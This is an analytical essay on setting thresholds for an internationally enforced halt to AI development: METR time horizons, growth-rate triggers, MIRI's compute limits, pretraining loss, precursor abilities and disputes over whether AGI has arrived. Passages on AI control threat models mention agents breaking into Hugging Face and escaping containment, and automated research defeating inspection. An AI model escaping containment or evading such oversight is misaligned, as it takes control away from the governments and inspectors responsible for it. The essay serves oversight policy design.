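Suppose the agency built 30 tasks of 167 hours each. If an agent succeeded at about half, the margin of error from the choice of tasks would be 18 percentage points either way. With the usual slope of METR's curve, that would make the horizon uncertain by a factor of about 2.4, or 4.5 months of progress at the faster pace. Using 96 tasks would reduce the factor to 1.6, or about 2.4 months of progress.

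The agency would then have to time people doing the tasks. If it wanted three successful attempts at each task and half of all attempts failed, the larger set would require 96 tasks × 6 attempts × 167 hours, or about 96,000 hours of skilled work. METR's original study used 2,529 hours. At $100 an hour, the work would cost $9.6 million, which is a lot for a nonprofit, but governments trying to control superintelligence could easily afford it.

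Time is a bigger problem than money. Somebody has to write the tasks, find several hundred qualified people and wait at least a month for them to finish. If this took six months, horizons would more than triple at the recent pace, and the agency would have to start by about March 2027 to have a suite ready for September. The people would also have to work without AI for a month, because AI help would make the tasks, and therefore the agents' horizons, look shorter. Few programmers now work that way, and the rule would be hard to enforce on people working from home.

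Experts could estimate the times instead, as METR already does for some tasks. But estimates and small samples add noise, and METR thinks correcting for noise in task lengths could lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. That would partly offset the increase ErnestScribbler found from counting failed human attempts, and rival states could each choose the correction they preferred.

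Testing would cost less with shorter tasks and a higher required success rate. An agent with a 50% horizon of 167 hours should have an 80% horizon of about 33 hours, so testers could look for 80% success on tasks of that length. The ratio between the two horizons varies from about four to six, which puts the equivalent threshold between 28 and 42 hours. Results at 80% are also more sensitive to broken tasks. Even so, the parties to a treaty could probably have this test ready a few months sooner, which might matter more than the loss of precision.

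### Whether length tracks danger

Nobody has shown that danger begins at any particular task length. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face months before METR reported a public model with a 27-hour horizon, so an agent evidently doesn't need to manage month-long tasks to escape containment. Public horizons were also far short of two months when METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate. If the two-month line is meant to stop AI from accelerating AI research, it probably comes too late.

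The threshold could also be too early for some purposes. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, which suggests that an agent might complete a month of well-specified programming and still be bad at deciding what to study. Writing a NeurIPS paper requires both skills. The two-month figure is based on the assumption that an agent able to do two months of METR's well-specified tasks could also do two months of research, but the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

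Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which each degree is the same increase in temperature. Doubling the task length from 27 hours to 54 might be a small improvement, and doubling it again to 108 an enormous one. A fixed threshold can still work, because it only requires that systems with longer horizons generally be more capable. But drafters can't say that a threshold of 167 hours leaves twice as much safety as one of 334.

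The difference between one agent and a large team is harder to deal with. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. METR's measure excludes jobs that people could easily divide up, which is a serious gap in a trigger for a halt. A thousand agents, each with a one-day horizon, might search a large program for security flaws in an afternoon, a job that would take one person years. The specimen clause covers groups of systems for this reason, but testing groups only on METR's kind of task would miss what they do best. The annex should include some projects that a team can divide, with a limit on total spending instead of a limit for each agent.

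### A trigger on the rate of growth

A treaty could instead start a halt when AI began to improve too quickly, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies do. Many measurement errors that distort task lengths cancel out in growth rates. ErnestScribbler found that METR's doubling time held up much better than its horizons. WeirdML's and METR's estimates of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon differ by a factor of three, but their doubling times are fairly close, at 4.8 months for WeirdML and 4.3 for METR's revised suite in January.

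Choosing a baseline for the rate is difficult. A doubling time of 3.6 months is 1.9 times as fast as METR's original seven-month trend, 1.5 times as fast as the trend since 2023 on the original tasks, and only 1.2 times as fast as that trend on the revised tasks. A trigger set at twice the normal pace would be almost met under the first baseline but far from met under the last. Lewis's objection is also much stronger here, because growth can be called faster only if equal steps on the scale mean equal improvements. If tasks across some range of lengths were about equally hard for AI, progress through that range would look like a sudden acceleration.

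Rate triggers are also slow. Suppose horizons began doubling every 1.4 months, five times as fast as the original trend, and the treaty required that pace to last six months before a halt. In that time, a 27-hour horizon would grow to about 530 hours, more than three working months. If horizons instead kept doubling every 3.6 months, as they do today, the trigger would never be met, even though a 27-hour horizon would grow to about 14 working years in three years.

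Directly measuring the speed of research requires access that rival states are unlikely to grant. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave evaluators extensive access, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative to avoid releasing information that could speed up other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A Chinese inspector at an American company would get less access. To measure a time horizon, inspectors need to run the model but don't need to learn how the company builds its successor.

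Some people would limit the rate of improvement without measuring it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and has since proposed a "speed limit" under which a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model from the AI Futures Project to produce the estimate in their title, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. The delay is short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months. Amodei opposes a pause, so his proposal isn't meant to replace a halt. An agency would also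 still need some measure to decide which models were "significantly" more capable.

A fixed task length is a better trigger for a halt than the growth rate, provided that the parties set it well below the level they fear. The growth rate is more useful for deciding when to prepare. The agency could publish a forecast date with each measurement, and the treaty could require inspectors, reference models and national laws to be in place once that date was less than 12 months away. METR's November figures already imply a date less than 12 months away for a threshold of one month at 50% success.

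## Stopping early enough with safety margins, compute limits and precursors

Time horizons and AGI scores describe models that already exist. If a treaty sets its trigger at the level of ability the parties fear, inspectors will learn that a model has reached that level only after someone has built it.

Containing such a model is much harder than not training it. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper, Barnett (2026) estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest open models are about one terabyte and fit on a cheap disk. Ordinary training also leaves many copies on many chips, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. Enforcing a halt after such a model had been trained would therefore require policing everyone who could run it, not just the few companies able to train its successor.

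### How far below the danger point

The trigger has to sit low enough to cover three gaps.

A model can gain ability between tests, so it may be just under the threshold in March and well over it in June. Inspectors can test unfinished versions during training, but METR needs at least a week or two for each evaluation, and an unfinished model hasn't yet had the later training that brings out much of its ability.

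Developers also add ability after the main training by training the model further, giving it tools or letting it work longer on each problem. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text after their main training but had capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The scores are probably from Epoch's index, in which case the 22-point gain is larger than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

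Finally, time passes **between a finding and a halt**, while states dispute the result, issue orders and locate the chips. MIRI's draft treaty gives its parties 120 days to move their larger chip clusters into declared facilities. If they started only after a model crossed the line, time horizons would double before they finished, at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months.

These gaps can be combined into a rough formula. If the parties fear a horizon of L hours, the trigger should be

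L ÷ (k × 2^(T/D))

where T is the time between tests plus the time needed to halt, D is the doubling time, and k is the factor by which later tools and training lengthen the horizon. Suppose the parties fear a horizon of one working month (167 hours), test every three months, need four months to halt, and expect later improvements to double a model's horizon. The trigger should then be about 22 hours, which public models have already passed. If the parties tested every month and could halt within a month, they could set it at about 57 hours. Faster inspectors would let companies keep working for longer.

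### MIRI's limits on training

Because of this timing problem, MIRI would limit computation, although it would prefer to limit ability directly. Article I of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* prohibits activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence as well as superintelligence itself, because its drafters don't know which step would produce it. The draft turns this into three limits:

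| Computation used in training | Rule | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^22 FLOP | Developers must report their code, data and expected FLOP, use only methods on an approved list, and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site | Hobbyists won't cross it by accident, since 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 in 2025) would take a week to reach it |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited | Nobody can stop people from using models they have downloaded, but governments can prevent large modifications |
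| More than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | MIRI expects models below this level to be safe with 2025 algorithms, and wants a buffer against better ones |

The highest limit was already below the frontier when MIRI proposed it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. MIRI estimates that a run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares such proposals, lists outright bans starting at 10^25 FLOP in the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and at 10^27 in the plans by Aguirre and by Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI. The European Union's threshold of 10^25 triggers extra duties but doesn't prohibit anything.

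MIRI acknowledges that its compute limits are a bet that nobody could train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP using methods from before the agreement, or with 10^22 FLOP using methods developed illegally afterward.

The draft deals with the first gap fairly well. Inspectors can ask for copies of a model during any training run above 10^22 FLOP, and the treaty's technical body can pause the run if they find worrying abilities or behavior. The limit on further training narrows the second gap but doesn't close it, because tools, better prompts and longer running time require no training. Existing laws have the same weakness. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that the EU threshold, like the 10^26 threshold in a since-revoked US executive order, creates no duties for running a model. Barnett suggests that a model that needs a lot of computing power to become dangerous may have to run in a large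 data center that inspectors already watch.

The drafters expected to revise the limits. The head of the technical body can change them immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approves it. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the body could also test new models to keep the limits up to date, and the parties would review the agreement every three years. The weak point is that either government could undo an emergency cut in the limits by withholding its approval for 30 days, even if the cut was a response to the discovery of a much more efficient way to train AI.

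### What a limit should count

Al Ramiah and colleagues compared several quantities that could trigger a pause:

| Metric | What it measures | Their view of it |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | Total calculations in a training run | Best main trigger, along with FLOPS |
| FLOPS | Calculations per second that a cluster of chips can do | Shows capacity for large-scale training |
| Memory operations per second | How fast the hardware can move data in and out of memory | Useful for a secondary check |
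| Arithmetic intensity | FLOPS divided by memory operations per second | Shows whether memory is holding the chips back |
| Interconnect bandwidth | How fast chips can share data | Matters for training across many chips |
| Capability evaluations | What a model can do | Useful for adjusting the compute limit |

Al Ramiah and colleagues reject the memory and bandwidth measures as main triggers because they are complicated and vary too much between systems. FLOP, the total number of operations, is easily confused with FLOPS, the number of operations per second, but the difference is important. A cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, a figure that appears in regulatory proposals, equals about 100,000 H100s. At full speed it would reach MIRI's 10^24 FLOP limit in under three hours, leaving inspectors almost no time to react. MIRI therefore also sets a speed threshold, requiring monitoring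 of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. A cluster of that size would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would keep the limit current by having an expert panel revise it whenever a model reached a given level of performance with less computation than the previous best. They want a substantial safety margin until the tests improve. They also want regulators to be able to act quickly, as the European Commission can when it updates the EU threshold without a full parliamentary vote.

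### How a fixed limit loosens

Better algorithms and data let developers get the same ability from less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, a training run of C FLOP after t years matches one of C × r^t FLOP at the start. The draft treaty uses a historical estimate of r = 3. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP after two years would match one of 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start, which is more computation than DeepSeek-V3's training used.

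Barnett gives a range of estimates from 3 to 60, and the difference is enormous:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What 10^24 FLOP is worth after two years | Limit needed after two years to keep ability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^20 |

In the first row, 16 unmonitored H100s could reach the lower limit in 81 days. In the second row, a single H100 could reach it in about three days, and no government could realistically watch every such chip. MIRI assumed that its agreement would take effect a year or two after it proposed the limits, so some of this loosening would happen before the agreement began.

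Progress at the scale of the limit may be slower than these figures suggest. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones, so gains measured at the frontier would overstate how fast models trained under a low limit improve. Evidence from very small runs fits this. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP using public methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models 3.7 times, for a combined gain of 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year. However, even the largest of these runs used 100,000 times less compute than MIRI's limit allows.

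Average rates also hide sudden jumps in efficiency. The draft treaty cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this can produce a model of comparable ability that stays below a legal threshold.

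*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that only very tight compute caps would dramatically slow algorithmic progress, and recommends combining caps with other measures. MIRI would also ban some research for this reason. Its definition of AI methods includes ways of selecting and generating data, which is sensible because Patel and Han traced much of the progress to data.

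### Whether anyone can predict dangerous ability

Drafters could set a smaller margin if they knew what a given amount of computation would produce. Developers can predict one result quite well, at least while their methods stay the same. It is called pretraining loss, and it measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before reinforcement learning. If the model gives probability pᵢ to each piece of text that actually comes next, its loss over N pieces is

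L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gives the correct next piece a probability of e^(−0.99), or 37%. At a loss of 0.76, the probability is 47%.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed loss, under the equivalent term log-perplexity, as a basis for shared safety standards. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, fitted two straight lines to the record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

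A safety margin based on the first three years of data would have been badly wrong. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures as 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the pace of those first three years, but less than five months at the more recent pace.

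The new pace may not last. *gw's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and that the delayed improvements then arrived all at once. That is plausible, but a trigger based on the old trend would still be inadequate, because a safety margin has to cover sudden catch-up as well as steady acceleration.

Predicting loss is also not enough, because somebody has to work out which abilities come with it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while later stages of training made the models far more capable. It quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote MIRI's book, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

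The opposite has happened too. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a METR note about why OpenAI's loss broke from its trend in 2026 when two capability indices, including Epoch's, did not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they benefit from producing more text while they work. A government tracking only loss would have missed much of the progress before 2026 and might have overestimated it afterward.

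A cap on loss would leave some gains in ability uncontrolled. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated from 19 open-weight reasoning models that models with the same loss still gained 6.9 points a year on Epoch's index, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If that held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the pace of progress (the 95% interval is 35% to 75% of the current pace). Ivanov also notes that companies could cheat, because a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite loss but could still be extremely capable.

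*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shares Anthropic's loss curve and agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and give them time to find better training methods. Loss could still be a useful alarm, because developers can track it during training, but it would be a poor substitute for a limit on total computation.

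### Precursors as a second margin

Another way to stop early is to halt development when a system shows a precursor ability. Barnett wants governments to restrain systems that are already dangerous, as well as systems that could substantially help someone build a catastrophically dangerous AI or that someone could modify to do so.

Automated AI research is the clearest case. MIRI thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, so inspectors could interview many of them to check that they weren't doing banned research. If an AI could do the same work, a company could discover better algorithms by running copies of it. The ban on large training runs would then quickly become less effective, and interviewing people would reveal much less.

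A precursor trigger can still come too late, because inspectors can only find the ability in a model that already exists. But a late halt does less harm if the precursor is not too dangerous itself. Automated research may be too dangerous, since Barnett thinks governments would have to control how such a model is used as well as how its successors are trained. They would therefore need to halt development before AI could do all of the research, but Barnett acknowledges that nobody knows how to measure when a system is capable enough to set off dangerous development by itself.

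Acting on precursors causes more false alarms, because a system can show one without ever leading to superintelligence. Longer lists make false alarms more likely. S. 5493 lists six precursor traits. If a harmless model has a 10% chance of showing each one, independently of the others, it has a 47% chance of showing at least one (1 − 0.9⁶). Real traits would probably overlap, which would lower the figure. Even so, drafters should include only precursors that would make a later halt much harder, starting with automated AI research.

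### The objection that low limits ban harmless systems

MIRI accepts that its limits would prohibit new models that nobody has shown to be dangerous. In explaining its thresholds, it said that the frontier models of the time, which were far above the limits, weren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense, and that setting a limit too low would give up a huge amount of value. A commenter on the explanation warned that regulators would find the proposal extreme, because California's threshold for a "frontier model" is 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times higher than MIRI's.

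MIRI replies by analogy that a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead should brake, even without being able to show that the next few meters are dangerous. The draft treaty would also make a halt less disruptive, because people could keep using existing models and the technical body could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. The parties could raise the limits later if they proved too strict, but might not be able to correct them if they were too loose.

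The last point is the strongest, although raising the limits would require the agreement of two rival governments. The analogy is less convincing because it doesn't show where the driver should stop. Nobody can prove that 10^23 FLOP is safe either, and another commenter thought that 10^20 might be enough for superintelligence, but a limit that low would be very impractical to enforce. The better argument for 10^24 is that developers had already trained dozens of models with more computation, and none had caused a catastrophe. But those models used older algorithms and data, so they are weaker evidence about a model trained with the same amount of computation and newer methods and data.

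## Checking the threshold against present systems and claims that AGI has arrived

MIRI knew that existing models exceeded its compute limits because it could compare the models' compute with those limits. A drafter who writes "AGI" into a treaty can't check as easily whether existing models cross the threshold, since well-informed people disagree about whether AGI already exists. Axios noted that Sanders announced his ban on superintelligence on September 3, 2026, the same day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's president said could qualify as AGI. If a treaty had required a halt at AGI, its parties would have had to decide that week whether to stop the industry.

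### Claims that AGI is here

In 2023 Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that ChatGPT and its rivals had achieved the most important parts of AGI. They looked for generality in five respects: topics, tasks, media such as text and images, languages, and "instructability", the ability to attempt a new task that a user describes in a prompt. Engineers chose a narrow program's tasks in advance, so Deep Blue only played chess, whereas users could ask a language model to do things its makers had never thought of. They compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognize as the first general-purpose electronic computer, even though today's computers far exceed it. A system can be general by this standard and still do many things badly, so a treaty that adopted it would have required a halt when chatbots were still making simple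 arithmetic mistakes.

Four academics, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, set a higher standard in the journal Nature in February 2026. Their starting point, which readers quote in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, was a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Erika Johnson, who summarized the article for the University of California, explains that they sorted the evidence into three tiers:

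- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation
- Expert level: gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning
- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific breakthroughs

They concluded that leading models had met the first two, and didn't require the third because few people meet it. They also wrote that any exact threshold for general intelligence is "inevitably arbitrary". This isn't a problem for a philosophical argument, but treaty drafters have to choose a threshold anyway and get a rival country to accept it.

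Greg Brockman's claim about Astra is better known and much less precise. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Android Authority reports that OpenAI isn't officially calling the model AGI. Brockman emphasized Astra's ability to operate a computer as a person would. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) adds that he once expected AGI to come in one big moment and now thinks it came in bits and pieces.

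Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wrote that "AGI has arrived". According to Information Age, OpenAI's Sam Altman said it was "sort of" here, or close, but called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". OpenAI's charter, however, defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most" economically valuable work. Forlini, a journalist, paraphrases this as "all" such work. The change does little harm in a news article, but in a treaty it could postpone a halt by years.

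### Denials and the standards behind them

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, reserves the term AGI for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he proposes training a system only on knowledge available by 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying that a system that managed this "would be AGI".

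The test is close to useless as a trigger, although passing it would be extremely impressive. Inspectors couldn't give it to Astra or any other finished model, because those models' training data already covers relativity. Someone would have to train a new model on old books and journals, which contain far less text than developers now use, so a failure might only show that the model had too little training data. Choosing a cutoff date is also difficult, because Einstein published early steps toward the theory in 1907 and 1911, and including them would give away part of the answer. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed, so the test demands much more than ordinary human intelligence.

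Hassabis has kept roughly the same definition of AGI, but his forecast has changed. heise's *Google DeepMind CEO* reported an earlier estimate of five to ten years at the earliest. In May 2026 he still broadly expected AGI around 2030, with 2029 a possibility, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). By October he expected it within two to three years, which would mean 2028 or 2029, according to Kanchwala's calculation in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

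Shane Legg's forecasts concern minimal AGI, the lower of his two standards. In September, he still gave it a 50% chance by 2028, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report on a Financial Times interview. On November 25, he put the chance before 2028 at more than 50%, with a provisional figure of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Taken literally, "before 2028" left about 13 months. So Legg does not think AGI has arrived, but he expects it sooner than most governments could ratify a treaty.

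Other critics say that present systems lack essential abilities. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply to the Nature article, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that language models lack persistent goals, cope unreliably with new situations, and need people to set their tasks and correct their work. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, told Information Age he was confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, because even a later version of Astra gave wrong answers to Google's elementary questions about coffee mugs and neon signs.

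### Disagreements about facts and disagreements about words

The best argument that AGI has arrived is that leading models meet the standard we apply to people. Nobody can do everything, yet most of us would credit a stranger with general intelligence after a short conversation and a little evidence of competence. We have far more evidence than that for leading models, across many languages and subjects. Denying that they are generally intelligent therefore requires a higher standard for machines than for people, and Chen and colleagues think most objections rely on one. For example, critics object that models make things up, though people have false memories, and that models have no bodies, though Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence.

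Asking for more evidence from a machine than from a person isn't necessarily bias. We can infer more about a person from the same evidence, because a model often lacks the related abilities that tend to come together in people. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accept a version of this point about professional exams, noting that a person who passes one probably has a range of related skills, whereas a developer may have trained a model narrowly on that type of question.

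The best argument on the other side is that general intelligence means dealing with whatever comes up, and no set of existing skills amounts to that. A new employee who has never seen a firm's software learns it within weeks and still knows it a year later. In an interview published by CMSWire, Hassabis called learning "almost a defining feature" of AGI. His interviewer replied that current models have a "goldfish brain", since the underlying model doesn't change. This argument is now somewhat weaker. Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar environments in ARC-AGI-3, which is a kind of learning even if the model itself doesn't change, and software can save what it learned.

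Neither side needs to be wrong about the facts for this disagreement to continue. Chen and Hassabis could agree on everything Astra can and can't do and still give different verdicts, because one requires about as much as we ask of an individual person and the other requires everything people can do. The disputes that a drafter will meet are of several kinds:

| Question | What people disagree about | What would settle it |
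|---|---|---|
| Does Astra outperform people at most economically valuable work? | Mostly facts | Trials on real jobs, once somebody has listed the jobs |
| How often do models fail at easy or unfamiliar tasks? | Facts | Repeated tests of models and people on new questions |
| Must AGI keep learning after its training ends? | Mostly words | A decision by the parties |
| Must it have physical skills? | Words | A decision by the parties |
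| Does it really understand anything? | Words and philosophy | Nothing an inspector could do |

Legg's disagreement with Brockman belongs in the first row. Legg accepted that organizations define AGI differently, but told the Financial Times that he thought Astra did not meet even OpenAI's definition. That is a factual claim that evidence could refute. Epoch AI's finding that no model met its standard for an employee gives his claim some support, although Epoch tested only the kind of work it does itself.

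Reliability is also a factual question. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin, people lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, while the models tended to give confident answers even when the researchers had flagged the uncertainty. Other parts of their case are now weaker. They wrote that models struggled with long tasks, but METR has since measured time horizons of up to 27 hours. They also played down AI proofs of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly because some had stayed open because they were obscure, an objection that would not apply to the Riemann hypothesis.

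In a comment on Daily Nous, Daniel Story points out that Chen and colleagues shift their definition of AGI mid-argument: they define it by what humans can do, then call it an "anthropocentric bias" to require a body. The systems they discuss fail at catching a ball, so anyone who says this doesn't count against them has to explain where cognition stops. A treaty could settle this in one sentence by saying whether physical skills count. Excluding them makes more sense for a halt, since a system without a body could pay people to do physical tasks.

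The last row of the table matters least to a drafter. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also on Daily Nous, repeats the old objection that a large enough look-up table, with a stored reply to every possible input, could give all the right answers without being intelligent. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the Nature article's claim to functionalism, a theory of mind that judges a machine by its behavior. Maudlin and Salvaggio may both be right about minds, but governments would want to control a look-up table that could explain how to shut down a power grid, whether or not philosophers called it intelligent.

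Autonomy is the opposite case, because it may be irrelevant to intelligence but is very relevant to a halt. Chen and colleagues argue that a system can be intelligent without setting its own goals, and compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. But fear of losing control mostly concerns systems that act. *Turing cycles* (2026), which objects to their question more than to their answer, points out that they slip from discussing general intelligence to discussing AGI. A drafter should be careful about doing the same, because showing that a system is intelligent takes different evidence from showing that it should trigger a halt.

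Forecasts made under different definitions can be decades apart. Nathan Benaich's State of AI Report, which grades its own predictions each year, ended its latest list with "AGI 2027" and no definition. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone could grade that prediction. He contrasts it with LEAP, a panel of experts and forecasters, for whom AGI must outperform the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work and cost no more than five times as much as people. LEAP's median date was 2050. Some of the gap comes from differences between the forecasters, and the panel answered in April and May, before the mathematical breakthroughs of the fall. But a treaty that used the term "AGI" without defining it would leave its parties free to pick either date.

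### Whether the goalposts moved

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse skeptics of moving the goalposts by deciding, whenever a machine passes a test, that the test never mattered. Quattrociocchi and colleagues make the opposite accusation, that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in a wide range of environments and others have weakened it to mean high scores on benchmarks or a large share of paid work. Both accusations can be true because they are about different people.

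Researchers had good reason to drop a test if critics had explained what was wrong with it before a machine passed it, and if the machine that passed lacked the ability the test was supposed to reveal.

**The Turing test**, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, has a judge exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. Erika Johnson reports that in a March 2025 experiment at UC San Diego, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human over the real person 73% of the time. The conversations lasted five minutes, and the researchers had told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona. Judges took GPT-4o for the human 21% of the time, slightly less often than they did ELIZA (23%), a vastly less capable 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions.

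Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, arguably passed the Turing test in 2014, about a decade before GPT-4.5. It fooled 33% of the judges in a contest with a pass mark of 30%, which the organizers took from Turing's prediction that machines would eventually fool an average judge at least that often after five minutes. The program could do almost nothing else. Philosophers had already been raising objections like Maudlin's for decades, so although GPT-4.5 did meet the standard, the standard lost its authority mainly because it was a poor measure.

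According to Forlini, OpenAI's previous best model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 5 scored 30%. Astra did far better, even with the standard software. Brockman declared the test saturated on the day of Astra's release. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, whom OpenAI quotes in its announcement, said that Astra had in effect reached human level on the test, but ARC Prize said publicly that it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

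The test covers only part of general intelligence, so denying that a high score proves AGI does not move the goalposts. Walsh describes the part it covers as fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems) and efficiency in adapting. Astra does seem good at working out unfamiliar environments, at least with suitable software, so the test remains a fair measure of that ability. Having "AGI" in the test's name probably encouraged people to treat a high score as proof of AGI.

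In February, Chen and colleagues left open the tier of major scientific discovery. Nine months later, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, proofs separating major classes in algebraic complexity theory and a proposed framework for quantum gravity within ten days. Most readers would count the proof of the Riemann hypothesis alone as a case of "revolutionary scientific breakthroughs". A treaty that had used those words as its trigger in February, assuming they described something remote, would have required a halt before the end of the year.

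Skeptics can still point out that, as VentureBeat reports, human researchers set the agenda, supplied the initial strategies and had to interpret the results. Whether this objection changes the standard for AGI depends on what the skeptic asked for earlier. Hassabis said before the November proofs that AGI should be able to invent conjectures as well as prove them, so he can consistently say that it hasn't arrived. Someone who had asked only for a great discovery, and then required that no human choose the problem, would be changing the standard because a machine had met it.

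### What happens if the line is already behind us

If existing systems already exceed a treaty's threshold, the parties must either halt at once or ignore what they signed. An immediate halt is fine if that is the intent, as in S. 5493 and MIRI's draft treaty. But if governments thought they were agreeing to stop later, and then find that a plausible reading of the text already required them to stop, their easiest response is to adopt another reading, after which the threshold will have little credibility.

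Countries would also favor the reading that suited their interests. A country whose companies were ahead would cite Hassabis's general relativity test to argue that AGI had not arrived, while a country that was behind would cite Chen and colleagues and demand an immediate halt. Both could make their case without lying, because respected scientists hold each view.

If reaching AGI triggered a halt, companies that now claim to have reached it would start to deny it. Walsh thinks OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money, and the company is preparing to sell shares to the public. But under a halt rule, Brockman's welcome to the AGI era would become evidence that his own company had crossed the threshold. Executives would presumably start to sound like Altman, who says that people at OpenAI talk more about a "continuous ramp" of superintelligence than about whether they have reached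 AGI. That description may be accurate, but it would also make a good legal defense, because a continuous ramp has no obvious point at which a company must stop.

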